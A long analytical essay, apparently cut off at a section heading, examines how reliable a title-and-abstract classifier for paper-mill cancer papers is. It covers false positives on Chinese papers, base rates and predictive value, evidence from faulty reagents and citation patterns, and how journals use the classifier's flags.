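Only the internal controls deliberately included papers from Taiwan and China. These made up 701 of the 2,202 original controls, so about 88 of the 275 internal controls should have come from them, roughly 75 from Taiwan and 13 from China. The other 187 or so were the same kinds of paper as the external controls.

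If the classifier wrongly flagged those 187 papers at the external rate of 0.9%, it flagged one or two of them. That leaves about 10 of the 12 false positives among the 88 papers from Taiwan and China, a rate of about 12%. Specificity on those 88 papers would be about 88%, well below the published 96% and 99%.

This is an inference from very small numbers, not a published result. Ten false positives out of 88 would be consistent with a true rate from 6% to 20%, and that range does not account for the uncertainty about how many of the 12 belong in this group. The team balanced its three sets of papers by label and not by country, so the internal validation could easily have included 75 or 100 papers from Taiwan and China instead of 88. Most papers in the group are also from Taiwan, and the classifier may perform differently on papers from mainland China.

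There are other possible explanations for the gap, and some have nothing to do with language:

- **The mix of external controls.** The main text does not say how many of the 3,100 came from the Nordic countries and how many from the four journals. Suppose that nine in ten came from the journals and that all 27 false positives were Nordic papers. The Nordic false positive rate would then be 8.7%. At that rate about eight of the 12 internal false positives would be Nordic, leaving only four among the papers from Taiwan and China.
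- **Topic.** Highly cited Taiwanese papers may more often concern the molecular biology of liver or lung cancer, which are common subjects among the cases. The classifier could then be reacting to what the papers are about and not to how their authors write. For a genuine author the flag would be just as wrong.
- **Wrong labels.** Some of the flagged controls could be undetected mill products. The team treated a high citation count as a sign that a Taiwanese paper was genuine, but its own later work found that flagged papers in molecular oncology received up to twice as many citations as unflagged ones.

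The clue still deserves attention because the classifier had been trained on similar papers. Its training set included about 420 highly cited Taiwanese papers labelled as genuine, along with the 71 or so Chinese ones. If it still flagged about one in eight of the similar papers held back for testing, it could do worse on ordinary Chinese papers, which the training controls did not include. Among 100,000 genuine papers, a false positive rate of 0.9% would produce about 900 wrong flags, and a rate of 12% would produce 12,000.

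The authors could also check this inference directly. They know which 12 internal controls the classifier flagged, so they could list the countries, journals and topics of those papers.

### Why a larger sample does not remove the problem

Barnett's team also applied the classifier to 33,159 papers published from 2012 to 2023 in 20 high-impact molecular oncology journals, and it flagged 4,085 of them (12.3%). In a Chinese news report on that study, *论文工厂造假论文引用量是真论文的两倍，部分期刊影响因子被夸大* (许, 2026), Adam Day, the founder of the British data company Clear Skies, said that earlier research had found that the tool misclassified some genuine papers as fake, and that it was unclear whether this had affected the new results. Barnett replied that the flagged papers might include some real research, but that with such a large sample this would not change the overall trends.

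Day has a competing screening tool, Papermill Alarm, and Chemistry World reported that six publishers were interested in it. His objection is still reasonable, and Barnett's reply answers only part of it. A large sample reduces the effect of random mistakes, since extra false flags in one year tend to be balanced by fewer in another, but it doesn't correct mistakes that consistently fall on the same kind of paper.

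Suppose a journal publishes no paper-mill products, and the classifier flags 12% of its Chinese papers and 1% of the rest. If 10% of the journal's papers are Chinese, the classifier flags 2.1% of all its papers. If the Chinese share grows to 50%, the flagged share rises to 6.5%. The flagged share roughly triples even though none of the papers are fake. Adding a million papers with the same mix would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

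The trends Barnett's team reports may still be real. Mills have certainly sold papers to researchers in China, and growth in that business would also raise the flagged share. However large the sample is, distinguishing that growth from false positives requires knowing the false positive rate for genuine Chinese papers.

The style of a mill's text may also have little to do with where its customers work. Scancar and colleagues mention research by Anna Abalkina on a Russian mill that sold publications to more than 800 scholars from at least 39 countries. A Chinese mill could likewise sell to a customer abroad, whose paper might then contain Chinese phrasing. An author's country is therefore not a reliable sign of the mill's country, but a Chinese scientist's honest paper could still be flagged if it is written in a similar style.

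### A test on ordinary Chinese papers

The most direct test would be to run the classifier on Chinese papers that investigators had verified as genuine, from the ordinary journals where most researchers publish. Scancar and colleagues suggest building a larger verified set, mainly to improve the labels. That set would be at least as useful for measuring false positives if the team kept it out of training.

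The investigators would draw a random sample of Chinese papers from mid-ranking journals, including many studies of one gene in one cancer. They would then ask the authors and their institutions for raw data, laboratory records and ethics approvals, and check the images and reagents. They should not know which papers the classifier had flagged, because a flag could make them more suspicious of an innocent mistake. For comparison, they would do the same checks on papers from other countries, matched by topic, year and type of journal.

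The team would then run the existing model on both groups with the threshold it used for the 2.6 million papers. If the classifier flagged about 1% of the verified papers in each group, the concern about Chinese authors would largely disappear. If it flagged 12% of the Chinese papers and 1% of the others, the published specificity would not apply to Chinese research. A high rate in both groups would suggest that the classifier has a problem with formulaic research from any country.

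A test like this could detect a large difference with 300 papers per group. If the false-positive rate were 12% in one group and 1% in the other, the classifier would wrongly flag 36 papers in the first and three in the second, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Detecting a smaller difference would take more papers, about 550 per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 4% and 8%.

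Verifying that papers are genuine would be difficult. Researchers who have lost their records or ignore a stranger's email may still have done honest work, and leaving out their papers could make the sample tidier than genuine research usually is. Some well-made fakes would also pass verification. If nine of the 300 verified Chinese papers were mill products, the classifier would probably flag about eight of them, which would add 2.7 percentage points to the apparent false positive rate. The investigators would need to re-examine the full evidence on every flagged paper before counting it as a false positive.

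A second experiment could separate the effect of language from that of topic. Editors could revise the English in genuine Chinese abstracts without altering the science, then run both versions through the model. If the scores dropped sharply after editing, the classifier would be responding to language. If they barely changed, topic or study structure would be a more likely cause of any excess flags. The team would have to run this test itself or give someone else access to the model.

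An easier check would use the flags the team already has and require no new verification. The first reports of paper-mill activity date from the 2010s, so Chinese cancer papers from the early 2000s should include very few mill products, and almost any flag on them would be a mistake. Scancar and colleagues report that around 1% of all cancer papers from those years were flagged. This is encouraging but not decisive, because if Chinese papers were 5% of the total, a false positive rate of 12% among them would add only 0.6 percentage points to the overall share. The team would need to report the early figures for China separately. Even a low rate would be only partly reassuring, because research topics have changed since then and the model's training cases come mostly from later years.

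Complaints from authors are unlikely to reveal the error rate, because the three journals that use the classifier on new submissions do not tell authors when it flags their work. The journals withhold this information so that mills cannot use it to adapt. People make the final decisions and do not reject a manuscript because of a flag alone, but an honest author whose paper gets extra scrutiny cannot know that the classifier made a mistake, and so cannot report it.

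## Indirect evidence from faulty reagents and citation patterns

Until someone tests the classifier on verified papers from ordinary journals, the best checks on its flags are indirect. The model's only input is a title and an abstract, so it has no information about a paper's citations or readers, and little about its laboratory reagents. If flagged papers have more problems with reagents or citations than similar unflagged papers, the classifier is probably detecting more than a style of writing. The papers compared must be similar because some topics may have both distinctive wording and more errors than usual. Barnett, Byrne and their colleagues have reported two such results, one on faulty reagents and one on citations.

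### Reagents that do not match their labels

A typical experiment on one gene uses short strings of DNA or RNA, often about 20 letters long. Some, called primers, let researchers measure the gene's activity. Others suppress the gene, and a control string that matches no human gene shows how the cells behave without that suppression. Readers can't tell by eye which gene a string matches, so peer reviewers can easily miss errors. But anyone can later check a published string with Blastn, a free program that searches known sequences for matches.

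The link with paper mills goes back to 48 near-identical gene papers that Byrne and Labbé found in 2017. According to Labbé, Grima and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-automated fact-checking of nucleotide sequence reagents in biomedical research publications*, 38 of them misidentified at least one reagent, and some of the errors made the reported results impossible. For example, authors used the same nucleotide sequence both to suppress a gene and as the control that should have suppressed nothing, yet reported different results for the two uses. Journals later retracted 14 of the 48.

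Labbé's team then built Seek & Blastn, a program that extracts the nucleotide sequences from a paper and checks whether each one matches the gene the authors named. In *Identification of human gene research articles with wrongly identified nucleotide sequences*, Park, West and colleagues (2022) ran it on more than 11,700 papers, manually checked the 3,423 it picked out, and found wrong sequences in 712. In *Verification of nucleotide sequence reagent identities in original publications*, Pathmendra, Park and colleagues (2024) did all their checking by hand. They found errors in 91 of the 500 papers that *Molecular Cancer* published in four selected years, and in 21 of 52 papers on microRNA or circular RNA in *Oncogene*.

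A third collection, by Oste and colleagues, concerns cell lines, populations of cells that laboratories grow for years and share. A line is misidentified if its cells don't match its label, and non-verifiable if nobody can trace its origin. Byrne recently noticed a faulty line in a liver cancer paper that a Springer Nature journal had retracted after nearly 200 citations. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature journal retracts error-ridden cancer biology paper cited nearly 200 times* (2026) explains that the paper's main cell line, SMMC-7721, is widely known to be erroneous.

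Scancar and colleagues ran the classifier on cancer papers from all three collections, after removing 29 that overlapped with their labelled papers:

| Collection | Type of fault | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oste and colleagues | Cell lines | 130 of 193 | 67% |
| Park and colleagues | DNA and RNA strings | 425 of 567 | 75% |
| Pathmendra and colleagues | DNA and RNA strings | 75 of 113 | 66% |
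| All three | | 630 of 873 | 72% |

### Why 72% is not a sensitivity

This 72% is not directly comparable with the 87% sensitivity from the labelled tests, because sensitivity is measured only on paper-mill products and nobody knows how many of the 873 papers came from mills. The 243 unflagged papers could be mill products that the classifier missed, or honest papers containing a mistake, which it correctly left unflagged. Scancar and colleagues say they did not intend the test as a direct measure of performance. They expected the classifier to flag most of the papers, but not all.

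Honest researchers also make these mistakes. Pathmendra and colleagues list several possible causes, including a copying error, a reagent designed from incorrect sequence data, and a wrong sequence reused from an earlier paper. Park and colleagues think some of the 712 papers in their study almost certainly report genuine research.

Faulty cell lines are even weaker evidence of a mill. Horbach and Halffman (2017), in *The ghosts of HeLa*, found 32,755 articles that had used misidentified cells, and the problem extended well beyond countries on the periphery of science. *Cell line authentication* describes checks on 747 manuscripts under consideration for peer review at a journal. Of their 4,138 human cell lines, 216 (5.2%) were misidentified. The manuscripts used five or six lines on average, so as many as 29% of them could have included a misidentified one.

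Some errors in DNA and RNA sequences are harder to excuse. Most of the faulty primer pairs that Park and colleagues examined should have produced no measurement, yet the papers reported the expected results. About a fifth of the wrong primers matched the intended gene in another species, usually rat or mouse, which is an unlikely mistake for a specialist in human genes. These details suggest that someone invented at least some of the experiments, but they don't show whether a mill or the authors did it.

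Because we don't know how many of the 873 papers are mill products, very different classifiers could have flagged 72% of them. Suppose the classifier flags 87% of the mill products in this group. If it also flags 5% of the genuine papers, then about 82% of the 873 must be mill products. If it flags half of the genuine papers, the share of mill products is only about 60%. The second classifier would be far less useful, but this test couldn't distinguish it from the first.

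### The missing comparison group

To show that flags are associated with faulty reagents, the team would also need the flag rate for similar papers with sound reagents. If that rate were also 72%, there would be no association.

The study has no such group, but its other results allow some rough comparisons. Most of the cancer papers in Park's collection came from *Oncology Reports*, a Spandidos journal. The 75% flagged in Park's collection is about twice the 38% flagged among all Spandidos cancer papers. The contrast looks larger for Pathmendra's collection, where the classifier flagged 66% of papers, compared with 12.3% of the papers in 20 high-impact molecular oncology journals that Barnett's team screened later.

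Neither comparison is fair, because the background rates cover many kinds of cancer research, while the faulty papers are nearly all laboratory studies of human genes. The faulty papers also often share other features with the papers used to train the classifier. Authors in China, mostly at hospitals, wrote 90% of the faulty *Oncology Reports* papers. The *Oncogene* papers were selected for topics such as microRNA, which is common in the titles of the training cases. The classifier might flag sound papers from the same hospitals on the same subjects almost as often as it flags the faulty ones.

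Park and colleagues found up to 157 of their 712 papers by searching for particular genes and drugs or for articles similar to known examples, most of which had wrong strings. A search for similar articles tends to find similar titles and abstracts, so it is less surprising that a text classifier flags these papers. This doesn't apply to the papers from *Oncology Reports*, where the team screened five years of open-access articles without search terms.

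Scancar and colleagues say that the classifier flagged papers with faulty reagents despite having no information about those reagents. It had no list of faulty cell lines, but abstracts often name the cells used, so its input may have included the names of faulty lines. According to the same study, some misidentified lines, such as BGC-823 and BEL-7402, appear almost exclusively in papers from Chinese institutions. An abstract that names one of them therefore contains another indirect sign of Chinese authorship.

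The earlier studies already provide most of the data needed for a proper comparison. Park and colleagues manually checked 1,709 papers from *Oncology Reports* and confirmed errors in 436, which leaves 1,273 without a confirmed error. Pathmendra and colleagues could check 334 papers in *Molecular Cancer*. They found wrong strings in 91 and unverifiable strings in another six, and the other 237 appeared sound. Byrne co-wrote both studies and the BMJ paper, so the team should be able to run the classifier on these papers fairly easily.

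If the classifier flagged 75% of the faulty papers in *Oncology Reports* and 35% of the sound ones, that would be good evidence that its flags depend on more than topic and journal. Rates of 75% and 70% would suggest that it mostly detects a type of gene study. The comparison would probably understate the classifier's ability to find mill papers, because mills can copy correct strings from other papers and some of the faulty papers contain honest mistakes. It would still be much more informative than the 72% alone.

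I would expect the sound papers to have a lower flag rate, but the published figures don't show how much lower.

### More citations but fewer readers

The second result comes from *Suspected distortion of citations in high-impact cancer journals*, which Barnett's team posted as a preprint in May 2026 and published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in October. The team compared the 4,085 flagged papers in the 20 molecular oncology journals with the unflagged ones. In the first one to three years after publication, flagged papers received 50 to 100% more citations but had fewer readers and online visits, according to Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026). They also mostly cited, and were cited by, other flagged papers.

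The classifier selected papers by their text. The citation patterns reported for the flagged papers are averages for the whole group, so an individual flagged paper may have an ordinary citation record. Rediff's description of about 4,000 papers "with fake citation patterns" wrongly implies that the papers were selected by their citations.

Barnett's explanation is that mills sell citations along with publications, and supply them by citing their earlier papers in new ones. Citations are for sale, and *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024) describes buying some for an invented scientist. Extra citations soon after publication would be especially valuable, because a journal's impact factor is based on citations to papers from the previous two years. 许 reports that the gap between flagged and unflagged papers did shrink as the papers aged.

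By one account, 57% of the citations to *Molecular Cancer* and the *Journal of Experimental & Clinical Cancer Research* came from flagged papers. The team estimated that mill papers may have raised the second journal's two-year citation rate, a measure it devised for the study, by 10 to 21% each year. BMC, the Springer Nature company that publishes both journals, said it was reviewing the findings but would not comment on whether suspect papers had inflated the journals' impact factors.

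Pathmendra and colleagues had already checked *Molecular Cancer* papers by hand. The share with wrongly identified nucleotide sequences rose from 10% in 2016 to 38% in 2020, while the journal's impact factor rose from 4.3 in 2014 to 27.4 in 2020. The checks didn't involve the classifier, so their agreement with its flags is useful evidence. It is not entirely independent, since Pathmendra and colleagues chose the journal partly because earlier screening had found faulty papers there. The faulty papers from 2020 also often concerned microRNA or circular RNA, so the same topics could explain both the errors and the flags.

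### Whether false positives could create the citation gap

Adam Day, who sells a rival detector and raised the problem of false positives, was commenting on this citation study. He told Live Science, in *Fake studies are slowing lifesaving medical research*, that paper-mill studies may make up a much larger share of some fields, such as cancer, than the roughly 3% he estimates for biology and medicine, so he is not arguing that paper mills are a minor problem.

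Barnett replied that the overall trends would survive. That is right if the errors are random, because random errors would make the published citation gap smaller than the real one. Suppose that mill products average 40 citations in their first years and genuine papers average 20. If half of the flagged papers are genuine ones picked at random, the flagged group averages 30 citations, and the apparent gap falls from 100% to 50%. Mill products that the classifier misses shrink the gap further by raising the average of the unflagged group.

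Errors concentrated in a popular topic can have the opposite effect. Both Park's and Pathmendra's teams note that papers on non-coding RNA, which includes microRNA, tend to attract many citations. In an invented example with no mill products, papers on non-coding RNA receive twice as many citations as others, and the classifier wrongly flags 40% of the non-coding RNA papers but only 5% of the rest.

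| Per 100 genuine papers | Citations per paper | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-coding RNA | 40 | 8 | 12 |
| Other topics | 20 | 4 | 76 |
| All papers | 24 | 12 | 88 |
| **Average citations in the group** | | **33.3** | **22.7** |

The classifier flags 12% of the papers, about the same share as in the real study, and the flagged papers receive 47% more citations, which is close to the lower end of the published gap. False positives concentrated in one country could also produce such a gap if papers from that country received more citations for other reasons, such as a large community of scientists who cite one another.

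Topic alone is a weaker explanation for why flagged papers mostly cite each other. Scientists cite work on their own subject, so some clustering is normal. Kojaku, Livan and Masuda (2021), in *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks*, therefore look for groups of journals that exchange far more citations than a statistical model of normal behaviour predicts. In the invented example, if 90% of every paper's references went to papers in its own topic group, about 27% of a flagged paper's references would go to other flagged papers, compared with 12% if references were chosen at random.

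That is a large increase, but well short of a majority. If "mostly" means more than half, the classifier would have to flag more than half of the papers in some narrower fields, such as circular RNA in stomach cancer, for topic to explain the pattern. That is possible, and the team could check by calculating the flag rate for each field.

The low readership is the hardest finding to attribute to a popular topic, which should attract readers as well as citations. If many of the citations were bought, one would expect the papers to be cited often but seldom opened. But the publisher's visitor counts leave out scientists who get papers from a national database or a colleague, so they could miss many readers of research that is popular in one country. Comparing flagged and unflagged papers by authors from the same country would help test this explanation.

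The citation study would be most convincing if it compared flagged and unflagged papers on the same topic and from the same country, journal and year. If flagged papers still had many more citations and fewer readers, Day's objection would be much weaker, because both groups would include the kinds of genuine papers most likely to create the gap when wrongly flagged.

The team could also test the gap without the classifier. The 91 *Molecular Cancer* papers with wrong strings had received 7,932 citations by January 2023, an average of 87 each. The team could compare them with the 237 papers from the same journal whose strings appeared sound, matched for year and topic. The classifier's false positives could not explain a similar gap between these two groups.

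## What a flag says about one paper

Barnett's reply to Day was about trends across thousands of papers. An editor or reader with a single flagged paper needs to know the chance that a mill produced it. The measured error rates are not enough to calculate this chance, which also depends on how common mill products are among papers of that kind.

### From error rates to a probability

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, combines the two. Consider the share of all papers that both come from a mill and carry a flag. It equals the prevalence multiplied by the sensitivity. It also equals the share of all papers that carry a flag multiplied by the positive predictive value, because that value is the fraction of flagged papers that come from mills. Both products describe the same papers, so:

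positive predictive value = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ share of all papers that carry a flag

The share of papers flagged is the share flagged correctly plus the share flagged wrongly. Writing it as this sum gives the longer formula used earlier.

This example assumes that 100 of 1,000 cancer papers come from mills and applies the internal validation's sensitivity of 87% and false positive rate of 4.4%.

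| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill products | 87 | 13 | 100 |
| Genuine papers | 39 | 861 | 900 |
| Total | 126 | 874 | 1,000 |

Of 126 flagged papers, 87 would be true positives, so the positive predictive value is 69%. Scancar and colleagues likewise report that at a prevalence of 10%, the value would be about 0.7 and around 30% of flagged papers would be false positives. They assumed the 10% because nobody knows the true prevalence.

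That 30% is the 39 wrongly flagged papers divided by all 126 flagged papers. The false positive rate divides the same 39 by the 900 genuine papers, which gives about 4%. If the false positive rate were 30%, the classifier would flag 270 genuine papers, and about three quarters of its flags would be wrong.

Some coverage doesn't mention that some flags are wrong. A caption in *AI analysis shows fake studies may be flooding cancer research worldwide* (Mathur, 2026) describes nearly one in ten cancer papers as "flagged as fake". On the team's own assumption, about three in ten of the flagged papers would be genuine.

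### How far the answer moves

The effect of a flag is easier to see in odds. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. A flag multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. The ratio is about 20 in the internal validation, so the odds become 20 to 9, which is again 69%. In the external validation, the ratio is about 100.

The table gives the chance that a paper is a mill product at four levels of prevalence.

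| Prevalence | Flagged, internal rates | Flagged, external rates | Not flagged, internal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 3% | 38% | 76% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 69% | 92% | 1.5% |
| 30% | 89% | 98% | 5.7% |

If 3% of papers come from paper mills, which is Day's estimate for biology and medicine as a whole, most flags would be wrong at the internal test's error rates, and about three quarters would be right at the external test's. Nearly all of that difference comes from the false positive rate, which was 4.4% in the internal test and 0.9% in the external one. Neither test included many ordinary papers from the fields where mills are most active.

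The 69% is uncertain because the internal validation had only 275 controls. The false positive rates compatible with its result give predictive values from 56% to 79% at the same prevalence. If the false positive rate were 12%, as it may be for papers from Taiwan and China judging by the internal results, the predictive value would be 45%.

The positive predictive value is also an average over all flagged papers. A paper that scored far above the threshold probably resembles the training cases more closely than one that barely reached it, and is more likely to come from a mill. Outsiders can't use this difference, because the study offers a list of the flagged papers but doesn't mention sharing their scores.

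### What a missing flag means

At 10% prevalence, about 1.5% of unflagged papers (13 of 874) would still be mill products. The absence of a flag cuts the odds that a paper came from a mill roughly sevenfold, but doesn't prove it is genuine. If 30% of a field's papers came from mills, about one unflagged paper in 18 would be a mill product.

These figures assume that the classifier catches 87% of mill products, a rate measured only on papers that somebody had already caught. If 10% of papers came from mills and the classifier caught only half of them because the rest used unfamiliar templates, 5.5% of unflagged papers would be mill products.

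Many papers have no flag because the team never screened them. The team excluded literature reviews, clinical trials, papers with abstracts shorter than 250 tokens, and anything published after 2024. The lack of a flag on one of these papers is no evidence about whether it came from a paper mill.

### Why one paper has no single prevalence

A paper published in 2021 about a gene in stomach cancer belongs to several groups at once, such as papers from 2021, stomach cancer papers and papers in its journal. Each group may have a different prevalence. The share of papers that the classifier flagged certainly varies a great deal:

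| Grouping | Lower shares flagged | Higher shares flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Year | About 1% in the early 2000s | More than 15% in the early 2020s |
| Subject | Under 2% in epidemiology and in survivorship and supportive care | 22% in gastric cancer, 21% in bone cancer |
| Journal or publisher | Around 10% at Springer Nature, Elsevier and Wiley | 67% in *European Review for Medical and Pharmacological Sciences* |
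| First author's country | 2% in the United States | 36% in China, 20% in Iran |

These shares of flagged papers are not prevalences, because they include papers flagged wrongly and leave out mill papers the classifier missed. But they differ so much that a single prevalence is unlikely to suit every paper.

The share of suspect manuscripts also varies between journals at the submission stage. It ranged from 2% to 46% in an analysis of 53,000 manuscripts submitted to six publishers, described in an article published by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. If those suspicions were correct and the internal rates applied, 29% of flags would be right at the least affected journal and 94% at the most affected one, so editors at the two journals would have reason to treat a flag differently.

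A narrower group of papers gives a more relevant prevalence, but the classifier's false positive rate in that group may differ from the published one. Imagine two papers from 2021, an American survey of sleep quality after breast cancer treatment and a report that a microRNA speeds up the growth of gastric cancer cells. Suppose that mills produce 0.5% of papers like the first and 30% of papers like the second. Suppose also that the classifier catches 87% of mill papers in both groups, but wrongly flags 1% of genuine papers like the first and 12% of those like the second, because genuine microRNA papers look more like the mill papers it was trained on.

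| Per 1,000 similar papers | Sleep survey | MicroRNA study |
|---|---|---|
| Mill products | 5 | 300 |
| Mill products flagged | 4 | 261 |
| Genuine papers flagged | 10 | 84 |
| **Chance that a flagged paper is a mill product** | **30%** | **76%** |

The flag is much stronger evidence against the sleep survey than against the microRNA study. It multiplies the odds that the paper came from a mill by 87 for the survey and by about seven for the study. The survey is still probably genuine because mill products are so rare among papers like it. Using the survey's 1% false positive rate for the microRNA study, even with the right prevalence, would give a 97% probability that the study came from a mill and greatly underestimate the chance of accusing an honest team.

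### Whether an author's country should count

Country is the most troubling of these groupings. If mills sell more papers to researchers in one country, knowing the country improves the estimate on average, and an editor with time to investigate ten manuscripts out of a hundred might want to use it. But honest authors in that country would then face more suspicion because other people there had bought papers, and they could do nothing to change that.

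The share of Chinese papers that the classifier flagged, 36%, equals the share that came from mills only if the classifier wrongly flagged exactly as many genuine papers as it missed mill papers. Suppose that 30% of Chinese cancer papers come from mills and that the classifier wrongly flags 14% of the genuine ones. Then 73% of its flags on Chinese papers would be right. A reader who took 36% as the prevalence of mill papers and used the internal error rates would instead calculate 92%. The wrong flags would have raised the estimated prevalence, making each flag look more reliable.

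The same mistake could grow over time. According to QUT, the team plans to improve the model as more confirmed cases become available. If publishers investigate Chinese papers more often than others, they will find more Chinese cases, and a model trained on those cases could become more likely to flag Chinese papers in general.

Ignoring the author's address doesn't fully solve the problem, because a paper's subject can be correlated with its country. Scancar and colleagues note that gastric and liver cancer are common in China, which may partly explain why papers on them are flagged so often. An editor who is stricter with gastric cancer papers will therefore be stricter with Chinese authors.

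A reasonable compromise is to consider country when studying the classifier's errors but not when judging a manuscript. Every flagged manuscript would get the same checks and need the same evidence for rejection, whatever country it came from. This would be slightly less efficient, but the loss should be small if the checks are good, because strong evidence about a paper soon outweighs any difference between countries in the starting odds that it came from a mill.

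### What a correct match leaves open

A paper that really does resemble retracted mill papers may not have come from a mill. Scancar and colleagues write that it may instead involve another form of misconduct, or be original work that mills copied or that was inspired by mill papers. They also list model error as a possible reason for a flag.

An honest paper can also be flagged because a mill copied it, which is especially unfair to its author. If a mill used an honest study from 2010 as a template and sold fifty versions of it, the original would look like another copy. Publication dates can help identify the original, since the copies must come later, but an early date alone doesn't prove that a paper is honest.

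Honest imitation is probably more common. A doctor writing a first research paper in a second language often borrows the structure and stock phrases of recent papers on the same topic. If many of those papers came from mills, the doctor's paper will read like a mill product even though the experiment was real.

Papers can also resemble one another because their authors used the same tools. *Paper mill or paper mine*, a preprint, investigates a surge of papers based on the Global Burden of Disease Study, a public database of worldwide estimates of illness and death. The researchers became suspicious when many such papers with Chinese affiliations suddenly began citing one of their own papers, on a statistical method. They examined 713 full articles for details such as software versions and shared code, and compared the figures in 180.

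They concluded that no specific mill was driving the increase and that many articles appeared to come from independent authors using shared resources. One possible source was a company in Guangzhou whose software combines AI writing tools with ready-made code for mass-producing papers from public health databases. The evidence for that link is incomplete because more than 99% of authors had not shared their analysis code. It is also possible that several smaller mills were involved.

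The QUT classifier might flag few of these papers, since it flagged less than 2% of epidemiology papers. But if hundreds of laboratory teams used one writing tool to describe their own experiments, their abstracts could also share phrases without any team having bought a manuscript.

Researchers who studied formulaic papers based on health data were careful about this distinction. Times Higher Education's *Flood of AI-assisted research 'weakening quality of science'* reports on their study, published in *PLOS Biology*. Many of the papers were of low quality, often examining a single variable and using only part of the available data without much justification, but the researchers said they did not mean to attribute individual manuscripts to paper mills.

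A proven link to a mill doesn't show that the data are fake, either. Some mills offer to pay researchers for adding co-authors to legitimate research, according to a briefing for the US House Science Committee (2022). The experiments in such a paper could be sound even though the author list is false.

### How three journals use the flags

The three journals that use the classifier run it before peer review, so editors can look into a suspicious manuscript before reviewers spend time on it. Scancar and colleagues say the editors also use other detection tools and the journals reject a manuscript only after finding serious integrity problems.

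This is a sensible use of a tool whose flags may be wrong three times in ten. But the second phase is a safeguard only if it brings in new evidence. An editor who sees a flag, rereads the abstract and finds it formulaic has mostly repeated the classifier's judgement. Counting both as separate evidence would make the case against the author look stronger than it is.

The journals have a realistic reason not to tell authors about a flag. A mill that submitted ten versions of a manuscript and learned which ones the classifier flagged could work out how to avoid detection, even without a copy of the model. But an honest author has a strong interest in answering a flag, and is often best able to clear up a mistake, by producing laboratory records.

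Journals could largely protect both interests by asking flagged authors for their records without saying why. Sending the same request to a random sample of unflagged authors would keep it from revealing much about the classifier and would help measure how often the flags are wrong. The drawback is extra work for authors and editors.

The case for secrecy also weakens as an investigation proceeds. Once an editor has found a specific fault, such as a reagent that doesn't match its gene, the journal can ask the author about it without mentioning the classifier. It should do so before rejecting the manuscript for misconduct, since the author may have an innocent explanation.

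Editors should give the records themselves much more weight than the speed of the reply. One research integrity expert told the House committee that it is a strong sign of a mill when a researcher who is not a native English speaker is too responsive or too willing to share data. Other screening methods treat a failure to answer as a warning sign, so an honest author in China could fall under suspicion either way.

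### Checks that could confirm or clear a paper

The best checks use evidence that the classifier never had. Some need only the published article:

- **Reagents and cell lines.** Anyone can check the DNA and RNA strings with Blastn and look up the cell lines.
- **Images.** Software and experts can look for copied or altered pictures. *How to fight fake papers*, a review of research on the subject, cites a 2018 study by Bucci that found manipulation in 6% of the biomedical articles it scanned. The figure was 22% for papers with images of gel electrophoresis, a technique that separates molecules by size. Manipulation this common can't all be taken as a sign of a mill.
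- **Authorship advertisements.** A match between a paper and an earlier offer to sell places on it is much more direct evidence. By searching for such matches, Abalkina linked 451 papers to a Russian mill, though she described the link only as possible.

Publishers can also examine records that readers never see. *How to fight fake papers* describes six articles in the *Journal of Community Psychology* whose reviewers always submitted their reports at the same time, which otherwise never happened at that journal. This suggests that one person or group controlled the reviews. Editors can look for similar patterns in email addresses and in manuscripts from supposedly unrelated authors.

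The authors and their institution hold the evidence most likely to clear a paper. Original instrument files, dated notebooks, ethics approvals and purchase records for reagents are hard to fabricate as a consistent set, especially years later. Stored samples are even better evidence because another laboratory can test them.

Most single checks will change the probability that a flagged paper is a mill product, but won't settle the question. As an invented example, suppose that probability is 69%, and that 40% of mill products but only 5% of similar genuine papers contain a wrong DNA or RNA string. Finding a wrong string would raise the probability to 95%. Finding none would lower it only to 58%, because most mill products in the example have correct strings. The calculation also assumes that genuine papers with wrong strings are no more likely to be flagged than other genuine papers, which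 nobody has tested.

A reader deciding whether to rely on a paper may not need to know whether a paper mill wrote it, because a wrong reagent can invalidate an experiment even if it was an honest mistake. If the reagents and images look sound but the data are unavailable, having an unconnected laboratory repeat the main experiment would help the reader more than a second opinion on the abstract's wording.

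## What the flagged share says about the whole literature

Nobody can check laboratory records for a quarter of a million flagged papers, so any estimate of how much cancer research comes from paper mills has to start from the number of flags and correct it for the classifier's errors.

### How the team assembled the papers

Scancar and colleagues began with PubMed's more than 38 million entries. They removed abstracts that were empty, cut short, unpunctuated or not in English, along with a few of unusual length, which left 24.8 million. They then kept only papers from 1999 to 2024 and deleted duplicates, which left 20.2 million. Of these, 17.4 million were journal articles other than literature reviews and clinical trials. They searched the titles and abstracts of these articles for 39 cancer terms and found 2,647,471 papers in 11,632 journals.

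Scancar and colleagues acknowledge that their search returned some papers that weren't about cancer. For example, an arthritis study that mentions tumor necrosis factor, a protein involved in inflammation, would match the term "tumor".

The 3,853 papers used to train and tune the model stayed in the collection. Only 1,926 of them were paper-mill cases, so they account for less than 1% of the flags.

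### Flags by year, country and journal

Most of the 261,245 flagged papers came from China, which produced 19% of the papers screened but 68% of those flagged.

| Group | Flagged | Screened | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers, 1999–2024 | 261,245 | 2,647,471 | 9.87% |
| China | 177,907 | 497,672 | 36% |
| Iran | 6,801 | 33,935 | 20% |
| Saudi Arabia | 1,607 | 10,308 | 16% |
| Egypt | 2,229 | 14,618 | 15% |
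| United States | 10,511 | about half a million | 2% |
| Top tenth of journals by impact factor, 2022 only | 3,383 | 28,991 | 12% |

The flagged share rose from around 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s. QUT puts the peak at over 16% in 2022. The number of flagged papers also peaked that year, then fell slightly in 2023 and 2024.

In the top tenth of journals by impact factor, the flagged share was low in the early 2000s and passed 10% in 2022. The minimum impact factor for this group rose from 3 in 1999 to 7 in 2021. If mills supply citations to their own papers, as Barnett suspects, they may have raised some journals' impact factors enough to move them into the top tenth, which could explain part of the increase in the flagged share.

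Three large publishers, Springer Nature, Elsevier and Wiley, together published about 108,000 flagged papers, or 41% of the total, although only around 10% of each company's cancer papers were flagged.

### What the confidence interval leaves out

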